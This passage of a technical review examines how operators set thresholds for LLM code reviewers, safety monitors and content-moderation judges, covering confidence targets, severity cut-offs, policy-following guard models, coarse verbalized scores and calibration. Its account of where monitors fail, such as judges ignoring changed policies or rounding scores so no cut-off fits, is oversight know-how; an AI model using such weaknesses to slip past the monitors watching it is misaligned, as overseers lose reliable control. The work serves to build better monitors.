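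When both kinds of error counted equally, the combined score accepted 58 to 68% of the patches. Its average loss was 0.79 per issue, compared with 0.86 for the reviewer's score alone, corrected in the same way. That is one fewer wrong decision in about 14 issues. Most of the benefit came from adding the second model, which did better alone than the reviewer alone for every system except GPT-5.5. With the same equal weighting, the single prompt had an average loss of 0.83, and it did slightly better than the modular version for Grok and Mistral. The single prompt also contained less information, since it included only the second model's one-word verdict and not the full score.

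At 10:1 the modular version rejected every patch. This gave it a loss of 1, well below the single prompt's 1.37 to 3.74, but a reviewer that rejects everything is no use to a programmer. A better threshold would have helped little. GPT-5.5, the best reviewer, gave the failing patch the higher risk in 73.5% of pairs (counting ties as half), which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9 if the two bell curves are equally wide. At that d′, even a perfectly placed threshold would accept only about 1.6% of the working patches, or three of the 200 in the test set. Code can apply the 10:1 policy correctly, but finding more patches that are safe enough to accept would require a better reviewer.

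A related experiment compared two ways of using outside evidence, through the prompt and in code. The reviewers received a WARNING or CLEAR card along with the card's reliability. If the cards are right 80% of the time, a WARNING should multiply the odds of failure by four and a CLEAR should divide them by four. In 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability, making this adjustment in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to take the card into account.

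### Naming the required certainty

An operator can tell a model how sure it must be instead of stating how bad each error is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a sentence to test questions to stop rewarding models for guessing. The sentence begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

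The penalty makes the target rational. If a model has probability q of being right and a mistake costs L points, answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average. That is more than zero when q > L/(1 + L), and setting L to t/(1 − t) turns the right-hand side into t. A target of 50% therefore goes with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

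This is the patch formula again, with L as the ratio of the two costs. It shows that an operator who names a degree of certainty is committing to a particular ratio. "Flag only if you are more than 90% certain" is the right instruction if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should have the monitor flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

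Most tests of whether models obey such targets use factual questions, which the model can answer or decline to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up paper from Kalai's group, tested targets of 50%, 75% and 90% on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the target rose. At 50%, stating the scoring rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at 75% and 90%, every model scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. A negative score means that the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the target.

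In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that ten models from 2025, most of them smaller or cheaper versions, responded even less to penalties. The models answered almost every question even when the penalty for a mistake was raised from 0.1 to 100 points. At penalties of 10 and above on a very hard exam, the models' decisions about whether to answer matched their stated confidence in only 12 to 62% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Applying the confidence cut-off in code raised every model's score, though all ten stayed below zero.

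Wang and colleagues also found that average stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, whereas Kudum and colleagues found that failure probabilities did change. The two studies used different tasks and models, but an average can also stay nearly the same while individual estimates change. Grok's average failure probability hardly changed between the two cost policies, but its estimates for individual patches did.

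Models have some internal estimate of confidence that affects whether they answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstaining in the second. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more.

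When Kumaran and colleagues raised the confidence threshold in the prompt, the same models abstained more, but they did not follow the stated threshold accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to do so only below 10% confidence, even though a blind guess among the four options had a 25% chance of being right.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the target number in a prompt from the effect of the words around it. The main test used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared prompts that stated a target with and without a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a target of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter target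 should never make a model answer more.

With the line in place, abstention had little room to rise. But for four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions in that format, the rate changed by at most 3.4 points. A similar contrast appears in *I-CALM* (2026), which combines stated confidence, payoffs and norms for responsible answering in one prompt. According to Moon's summary of its results, changing the reward for abstaining had far more effect than changing the penalty for errors.

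Adding "reply ESCALATE if you are less than 90% sure" to a monitor's prompt might produce many more escalations, perhaps because the prompt now names escalation as an option. An operator could easily mistake this for control over the monitor's strictness. Changing 90% to 70% and leaving every other word alone would test whether the number itself matters.

Moon also tested whether the models failed because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. The prompt supplied that probability along with the target, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to estimate the probability themselves, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

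Small models are a poor guide to how a frontier model will compare a probability with a threshold. In Kudum and colleagues' study, three of the four reviewers followed a threshold stated in the prompt almost 90% of the time or more. Those three mostly compared the two numbers correctly, but their probability estimates were unreliable.

### Training a model to follow the target

Training can make a model respond to an explicit confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, first worked out why an earlier method had failed. That method trained a model on questions with random targets and scored its answers with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but the trained model behaved the same way at every target.

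The cause was a routine step in the training algorithm. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. The algorithm usually divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point with a target of 50% and 9 points with a target of 90%. After the division, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73 in both cases, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It makes a difference only in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

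Without the division, the values are +0.5 and −1.5 for the 50% target and +2.5 and −7.5 for the 90% target. The model can now learn the difference between the targets, but questions with high targets dominate the training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the scores by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This shrinks the large penalties without changing the best decision, because every score for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number.

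As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics problems, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of one percentage point, including above the 90% maximum used in training. The target therefore worked much more like a numerical threshold than anything achieved by prompting an untrained model.

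The model responded to the target but did not always meet it. Its accuracy was 81% when the target was 90%, and on one set of obscure factual questions it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points. A larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points on the same set, although its accuracy over all the test questions combined was almost always at or above the target.

Moon tried a simpler kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, using examples of when to answer and when to abstain at targets of 50% and 90%. At an unseen target of 30%, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter target of 50%. After training on four targets, it answered fewer questions at stricter targets, as it should. But after either kind of training, the model's behaviour still depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised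 the share of questions it answered at a target of 75% from 5% or less to more than 90%.

These methods require access to the model's weights, which operators of commercial models usually don't have. He et al. trained their models to judge their own answers to questions. It is not yet known whether the same training would teach a monitor to follow a target when judging another agent's actions.

### Words instead of numbers

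Instead of a percentage, a prompt may use words, such as an instruction to flag an action that is "likely" to be harmful or looks "highly suspicious". The threshold then depends on how the model interprets those words. If it takes "likely" to mean 60%, the penalty formula implies that a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss. At 80%, a false alarm is 4 times as bad. The ratio rises faster near the top of the scale, so "almost certain" implies a ratio of 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

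*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studied these readings by asking models to turn probability words into numbers from 0 to 100. In preliminary tests, some models reversed the scale, giving higher numbers to less likely events. The researchers then defined 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt and added that a higher number always means a more likely event. If a monitor that writes out a score made the same mistake, the code would flag the safest actions, so the direction of the scale is worth checking on a few obvious cases.

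"Highly suspicious" has another ambiguity because it can describe either how an action looks or how likely it is to be harmful. An agent that deletes a folder of logs may look highly suspicious until the reader finds the user's request to delete them. One model might flag the deletion because of how it looks, while another might first check whether anything explains it.

An operator can keep the words and define each one as a range of probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues had models rate their confidence in ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with each class covering a tenth of the probability scale. Those ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. With defined words, the judge still has to estimate the risk and compare it with the stated range. The small models in Moon's test mostly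 failed at the comparison, even when the prompt supplied the estimate.

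## Strict, moderate and loose rules in content moderation

Online platforms have different rules about what to remove. X allows consensual adult content if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. A moderation model that serves both has to apply different rules to each. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether such models can switch between stricter and looser rules, and a model trained to do so.

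### Three sets of correct answers

In FlexBench, the strictness setting, τ, changes which answer is correct. Every item has one of five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict regime allows only benign items, the moderate regime also allows low severity, and the loose regime allows everything below high. For example, the scoring guide gives a reply like "I want to take revenge on that person" 45 to 50 points out of 100, which is moderate severity, so the strict and moderate regimes ban it and the loose regime allows it.

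The benchmark has 2,000 user requests and 2,000 AI replies, all from public datasets. An LLM proposed a risk category and severity for each item, human annotators checked and corrected the labels in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The LLM's labels agreed with the human labels for 70% of requests and 63% of replies, so severity is partly a matter of opinion. Half the items are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four severity levels. A perfect moderator would therefore flag 50% of items under the strict regime, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one.

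Ding and colleagues set the strictness of existing moderators in three ways. They gave three general-purpose LLMs a written prompt for each regime. For three guard models (LLMs trained to label text safe or unsafe), they calculated the probability of the answer "unsafe" and used separate validation items to choose a threshold for each regime. Two other models already gave severity levels, so the researchers chose a cut-off level for each regime. The table shows the F1 scores in percent, with a calculated baseline in the first row.

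| Moderator | How strictness was set | Requests: strict / moderate / loose | Replies: strict / moderate / loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | – | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt | 70.8 / 68.0 / 66.1 | 74.3 / 78.1 / 70.2 |
| Doubao-1.8 | Prompt | 78.1 / 79.9 / 73.8 | 73.5 / 81.2 / 73.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Probability threshold | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
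| WildGuard-7B | Probability threshold | 78.8 / 74.4 / 59.2 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Probability threshold | 66.7 / 54.0 / 56.6 | 66.7 / 70.5 / 69.7 |
| BingoGuard-8B | Severity level | 81.8 / 72.5 / 68.3 | 74.8 / 78.4 / 76.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-8B | Severity level | – | 74.5 / 82.0 / 74.2 |
| FlexGuard | Score, fixed cut-offs | 80.6 / 83.6 / 76.6 | 75.8 / 83.2 / 77.0 |
| FlexGuard | Score, tuned cut-offs | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |

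On requests, Qwen3Guard lost 16 points between the strict and loose regimes and WildGuard lost almost 20. GPT-5 scored about 7 points higher in its best regime than in its worst. Ding and colleagues conclude that neither prompts nor thresholds keep a moderator reliable when the regime changes.

However, part of the loss comes from the mix of items, because F1 depends on precision, which falls as bad items become rarer. A moderator with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 15% in every regime would score 82 under strict, 78 under moderate and 71 under loose. Some of the thresholds also failed. WildGuard scored 54.5 on replies, exactly what flagging everything would score, while its ordinary safe/unsafe answers scored 77.5 on the same items. How well a numerical threshold works depends on the quality of the scores and the method for choosing it.

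FlexBench also tests wording less than its design suggests. In the paper's appendix, the strict and moderate prompts for judging requests are identical, and so are the moderate and loose prompts for judging replies. If the researchers used these prompts, GPT-5's score on requests rose from 71.0 to 77.6 because the correct answers changed, apart from random variation between runs.

Only one change of wording remains for each task. The stricter version calls for refusing anything with "actionable" guidance, and the looser one calls for refusing only a complete or nearly complete procedure. Even this distinction fits requests poorly, since someone who asks how to build a weapon has not provided any guidance. Ding and colleagues also don't report how many items each model flagged under each prompt, so we can't tell from their results how far the wording moved the operating point.

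### A severity score with three cut-offs

FlexGuard gives each item a risk category and a score from 0 to 100, and code applies the cut-off. Ding and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in four steps:

1. A stronger LLM, Doubao-1.6-Pro, read items from two public safety datasets and wrote a category, a score and an explanation for each, following a detailed scoring guide.
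2. The researchers adjusted the scores to agree with the datasets' own safe/unsafe labels. They squeezed the scores of safe items into the range 0 to 40 and those of unsafe items into 40 to 100. A raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe item and 82 for an unsafe one.
3. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the explanations, categories and adjusted scores.
4. They trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for the right category and lost 1 for a wrong one. It also earned 2 − 4e/E points for its score, where e is the distance from the target score and E is the largest distance possible for that target. An exact score earned 2 points and the worst possible score lost 2.

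An operator can use the scoring guide's cut-offs of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. With a few hundred labelled examples, the operator can instead try every cut-off and keep the one with the highest F1.

FlexGuard's main advantage over the prompted models was higher accuracy. With the fixed cut-offs, it beat Doubao-1.8, the best prompted model on requests, by two to four points in every regime on both tasks. Its accuracy was not much steadier across regimes than theirs. With tuned cut-offs, its best and worst regimes were 5.7 points apart on requests, compared with 4.7 to 6.6 for the three prompted models, and 6.9 points apart on replies, compared with 7.2 to 7.8.

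It is hard to say how much of that accuracy comes from using a score. Ding and colleagues did not ask GPT-5 or Doubao-1.8 for scores on FlexBench, and did not give the untrained Qwen3-8B the strictness prompts. FlexGuard also learned from the scoring guide that the benchmark's annotators used, while the prompted models got a two-line standard.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between versions of Qwen3-8B with different training. A version trained only on safe/unsafe labels, with a probability threshold for each regime, averaged 64 on requests and 65 on replies. Training to imitate the adjusted severity scores raised both averages to 78, and reinforcement learning raised them to 82 and 80. Most of the gain therefore came from teaching the model degrees of severity. Training on a single boundary between safe and unsafe does little to teach a model to rank the items on either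 side by how bad they are.

### One message under two policies

FlexGuard's score measures how bad an item is, whereas the failure probabilities in Kudum and colleagues' code reviews measured how likely a patch was to be bad. Moving a cut-off on severity changes what counts as a violation, while moving one on probability changes how much evidence the judge needs. The severity cut-off works in FlexBench because the three regimes are nested, so the moderate and strict regimes also ban anything that the loose regime bans.

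Real policies often differ in more than overall strictness, and one can be stricter than another on some topics but looser on others. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) used a base policy that allows neutral information about sex and bans most content about self-harm other than news, research and help for victims. They also wrote a variant that bans any mention of sex and allows all content about self-harm.

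The base policy allows the question "How often do married couples have sex?" and the variant bans it. The question's meaning is clear, so a good judge would put the probability of a violation near 0 under the base policy and near 1 under the variant. The verdicts differ only because the written policies differ, and requiring 90% certainty instead of 50% would change neither one.

A severity cut-off can't reproduce the change either. If the question scores 10, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to 10 to catch it. That would also catch a post encouraging self-harm that scores 85, which the variant allows. Separate cut-offs for each category would help, but FlexGuard puts self-harm in the same category as violence, so an operator could not exempt one without the other.

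If the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the message "Anyone want some fun tonight?" is about sex, the variant flags it at a threshold of 20% and lets it through at 50%, with no change to the policy. An operator who wants fewer false alarms on messages like this should raise the threshold, because rewriting the definition of sexual content could also change the verdict on the first question.

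### Models that read the operator's policy

Some moderation models take the policy as part of their input. The best known are the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as open-weight reasoning models trained to label content under whatever policy the operator supplies. The trade publication TechInformed reported that they beat GPT-5 on an internal OpenAI test that used several policies, although classifiers trained on large labelled datasets could do better on some complex risks.

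Models are worse at following a policy that conflicts with their training. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on the variant above and on a stricter policy that bans even neutral mentions of any listed topic. On 779 items in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the base policy, which suggests they mostly applied a standard learned in training. Most could, however, follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe.

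The judges became more responsive, changing more than twice as many verdicts, when Alloula and colleagues removed the word "unsafe" and asked them to sort requests into categories 1 and 2. Balanced accuracy on requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the variant, but only from 54.1% to 55.9% under the stricter policy. The new prompt also described what belonged in each category, topic by topic, so the neutral labels may explain only part of the improvement.

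In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much larger changes when they altered only the strictness of a policy. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient policy that covered the same risks. The lenient one used phrases such as "clear and significant violations" in place of "any violation". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and almost all of them went from unsafe to safe, so these judges could follow an instruction to be more lenient about familiar risks. The researchers deliberately sampled many ambiguous cases, so typical records would probably produce fewer changes.

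Long policies are also difficult to apply because their rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a policy and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditional rules, for about 29 in all, and the hardest level rewrote the policies in invented terms. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

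| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

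This measure is demanding, since a mistake about one rule makes the whole list wrong, and an operator often needs only a single verdict. But gpt-oss-safeguard's rise from 2.0% to 42.3% shows that it could apply most rules when the researchers had first gathered the exceptions and conditions for each one. An operator can do the same by splitting a long policy into separate checks, though this requires more calls to the model.

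*LPG* (2026) tests more directly whether a verdict depends on the supplied rules. It deletes only the rule that an unsafe item broke, which should change the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for custom policies, did so in only 36%.

Exceptions also made models less accurate in a test based on posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted posts about conflict between men and women into four risk levels, then added exceptions that changed the correct level for 20% of them. A Qwen3.5 model with the policy in its prompt had an average recall of 50% across the four levels before the change and 46% after it. A fine-tuned version fell further, from 77% to 66%, but still had much higher recall.

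Lu and colleagues' own system compares a post with a library of 40,000 past decisions and classifies it by a vote among the most similar ones. Its recall barely fell, from 84% to 83%. Moderators change its policy by relabelling past decisions. Here they would need to relabel about 8,000 if the library changed in the same proportion as the whole dataset.

Adding detail to a policy can change how much a model flags, even without an instruction to be stricter or more lenient. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky at several levels of detail. On 1,000 random posts, 27 of which human annotators judged harmful, the models flagged most when they had just the names and short descriptions of the banned categories. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up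 to 25%. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

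## Asking for a score and setting the cut-off in code

In Kudum and colleagues' modular reviewer, the model gave only a probability and code decided what to do with it. The same design works for any monitor. The operator prompts the model for the probability that an action is harmful, without mentioning how bad each kind of mistake would be, since that can shift the answer. The code then applies a cut-off such as 0.7, which the operator can lower to 0.6 to make the monitor stricter. The operator can work out the error rates at every cut-off from the scores in a single run over a labelled test set.

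The score can be a token probability, the probability the model assigns to a token (a word or piece of a word) such as "unsafe" just before writing its verdict. Operators who can't see these probabilities usually ask for a verbalized score, a probability or rating that the model writes out as text. Models tend to use only a few different verbalized scores, and these often don't match how frequently the cases turn out to be bad. For choosing an operating point, having too few different scores is usually the bigger problem.

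### How many cut-offs a verbalized score offers

Beyazit and colleagues asked three models for probabilities on about 42,000 cases from 11 yes/no datasets. The questions ranged from the sentiment of film reviews to whether a patient has heart disease. They also had the token probabilities for one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model and type of score | Distinct scores | Granularity: precision | Granularity: recall | Granularity: false-positive rate |
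|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, verbalized | 16 | 0.080 | 0.450 | 0.191 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, verbalized | 23 | 0.085 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| Qwen 32B, verbalized | 21 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Qwen 32B, token probability | 41,671 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The last three columns give the operational granularity. For recall, the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into equal cells, and the granularity is the narrowest cell width at which every cell contains a recall that some cut-off achieves. A small value means the operator can adjust recall in small steps anywhere on the scale.

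At Claude 3 Sonnet's 0.45, the cells run from 0 to 45%, from 45% to 90%, and from 90% to 100%. An operator who needs 95% recall can therefore count only on having a cut-off that gives more than 90%. It might give 91%, which is too low, or 99.9%, with many more false alarms than necessary. A value of 0.45 also means that no cut-off gives a recall within one wide range, either from about 0 to 45% or from about 45% to 90%. If it is the upper range, an operator with too many false alarms can't reduce them by giving up a little recall, because the next cut-off below 90% catches fewer than half of the bad cases.

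The models used few distinct values because they rounded. All three usually gave numbers ending in 0 or 5, whatever the task. Beyazit and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human writing, since people also favor round numbers. The Qwen model's token probabilities varied almost continuously over the same cases, so they carried finer information than the numbers it wrote.

### Trying to get finer scores

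Asking for finer numbers helps little. On the combined data, Claude 3 Sonnet used 15 distinct values whether the scale ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Discouraging multiples of 0.05 raised the count to 34, and asking for two decimal places raised it to 41. Asking for 20 separate guesses in one reply and having the code pick one at random produced 103 values, but lowered the average area under the ROC curve on the separate datasets from 0.80 to 0.76.

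Three prompts made the Qwen model's ranking progressively worse as their instructions became more detailed. The most detailed prompt told the model to give each feature of a case a number and a weight and to work through the calculation. Compared with the simplest prompt, this raised the number of distinct scores from 28 to 179 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.775 to 0.633. The extra digits came from arithmetic on weights the model had made up, so two cases could score 0.613 and 0.627 without any real difference in risk.

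Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found the same problem when they asked for three decimal places. The area under the precision-recall curve fell in all six combinations of model and dataset they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on questions about medical abstracts, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

Beyazit and colleagues had more success changing the scores after the model wrote them. The table shows their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on the combined data.

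| Method | Calls per case | Distinct scores | Granularity: recall | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 15 | 0.451 | 0.73 |
| Voting over 20 runs | 20 | 97 | 0.552 | 0.73 |
| Average score over 20 runs | 20 | 2,291 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Added noise | 1 | 18,673 | 0.037 | 0.72 |
| Noise with a trained correction | 1 | 20,596 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| The same, using two scores | 2 | 20,607 | 0.001 | 0.79 |

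Averaging 20 scores gave fine control and better rankings, but it costs 20 times as much. Counting the verdicts from 20 runs was no better than asking once, probably because in most cases the model gave the same verdict all 20 times.

The noise method adds a small random amount to each score, always less than the distance to the next higher score that the model has used. Cases with different scores keep their order, and cases with the same score end up in a random order, so the operator can flag only some of the tied cases. Suppose the operator needs 95% recall. A cut-off of 0.8 gives 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, while 0.7 gives 98% and 15%. Flagging every case that scores 0.8 or more, plus a random 62.5% of the cases that score exactly 0.7, gives 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 11.25%. However, the noise adds no information about the tied cases, and two identical actions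 can get different decisions.

The trained correction is a small neural network that takes the model's scores and some noise and produces a new score. It was trained on about 21,000 labelled cases to correct mistakes that recur throughout the data. For example, cases scored 0.6 may be positive more often than cases scored 0.7. With two scores per case, it did about as well as averaging 20 scores, though its margin of error was 0.05. On the separate datasets, many of them small, it did no better than noise alone.

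### Newer models also round

Beyazit and colleagues' three models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models also tend to repeat the same few scores. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, on three sets of yes/no questions. The models' stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of the cases shared the most common level. Sun and colleagues counted "90% sure it's yes" and "90% sure it's no" as the same level, so a monitor with a cut-off on the probability of harm could have up to about twice as many settings. Rare values were also less likely to appear because the test sets had only about 300 cases.

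A judge that answers "harmless, 95% confident" is giving a 5% probability of harm, so its confidence has to be converted into that probability. Sun and colleagues did this and found that most of the stronger models ranked cases well despite the small number of levels.

They also asked each model ten narrower questions about every case and combined the answers with a formula fitted to labelled data. The median number of score levels rose from 6 to 228, but the ranking improved in only 4 of 25 combinations of model and dataset. Using ten paraphrases of the original question instead improved it in 9 of 25. Weak models benefited most, and strong ones often got worse. On the medical questions, the narrower questions reduced GPT-4.1 mini's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.953 to 0.667.

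In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer exam and mathematics questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100. In every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the 0 to 100 scale did, so a wider scale may only look more precise.

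Ten or twenty levels can be enough if some fall near the cut-off the operator needs, but often none do when the operator can accept very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had the open-weight model QwQ-32B classify texts from nine safety datasets and chose cut-offs that kept the false-positive rate at or below 1%. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, recall averaged 31% with token probabilities and 10% with verbalized scores. On XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly treat harmless text as dangerous, recall was 95% with token probabilities and zero with verbalized scores.

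The two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly overall, with a correlation above 0.8. But if 3% of harmless texts get the highest score the model ever writes, no cut-off can produce a false-positive rate of 1%. The operator must either accept a 3% rate or flag nothing.

### Calibration error

A score is calibrated if its value matches how often the cases turn out to be bad. Of all the actions that score 0.8, for instance, 80% should be harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from this ideal. Sort the N cases into bins with similar scores, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of bad cases, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of cases in each bin, n:

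ECE = Σ (n / N) × |observed share − average score|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

| Score | Actions | Harmful | Observed share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.081 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | | 0.19 |

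(Many papers compare a judge's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are right. The arithmetic is the same.)

This judge's scores all overstate the risk, but they rank the actions well. The share of harmful actions always rises with the score, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.93. A cut-off at 0.80 catches 84 of the 100 harmful actions and flags 66 of the 900 harmless ones. An operator who has measured those error rates can use the cut-off even though a score of 0.80 corresponds to only a 40% chance of harm.

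Calibration matters when the operator calculates the cut-off from how bad misses and false alarms are. If they are equally bad, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.5. Applying this cut-off to the raw scores flags 300 actions and produces 214 errors, 207 of them false alarms. Applying it to the observed shares flags only the 50 actions in the 0.95 row and produces 62 errors. Calibration also matters if a person takes the score literally.

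A low ECE does not make a score useful either. A judge that scored all 1,000 of these actions at 0.10 would have an ECE of zero, because exactly 10% are harmful, but no cut-off could separate the harmful ones from the rest.

Cacioli explains the problem using signal detection theory: expected calibration error (ECE) mixes sensitivity with the criterion, which here means how readily the model gives high confidence. The operator needs a better model if sensitivity is poor, but only needs to adjust the cut-off or the scores if the criterion alone is wrong.

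In Cacioli's example, two small models answered trivia questions. Llama 3 8B had a lower ECE than Mistral 7B (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had the higher estimated sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39). The example is weaker than the principle it illustrates, because Mistral's estimated sensitivity fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the scores differently, and its area under the ROC curve was lower than Llama's (0.71 against 0.77).

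*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is a clearer example. Six open-weight models decided whether to flag about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu recorded the token probability of each verdict and the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10. The d′ and c columns are calculated from Hu's error rates.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c | ECE, token | ECE, verbalized |
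|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 19% | 2.25 | −0.23 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 27% | 2.05 | −0.42 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 15% | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 40% | 1.52 | −0.51 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 10% | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 0.40 | −1.23 | 0.368 | 0.189 |

OLMo has one of the two lowest calibration errors for token probabilities and easily the lowest for verbalized confidence, but it misses more than half of the harmful texts. Gemma is worse calibrated on both measures but much better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. An operator who chose the model with the lowest calibration error could therefore get one that is worse at detecting harmful texts.

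### How well calibrated judges and guard models are

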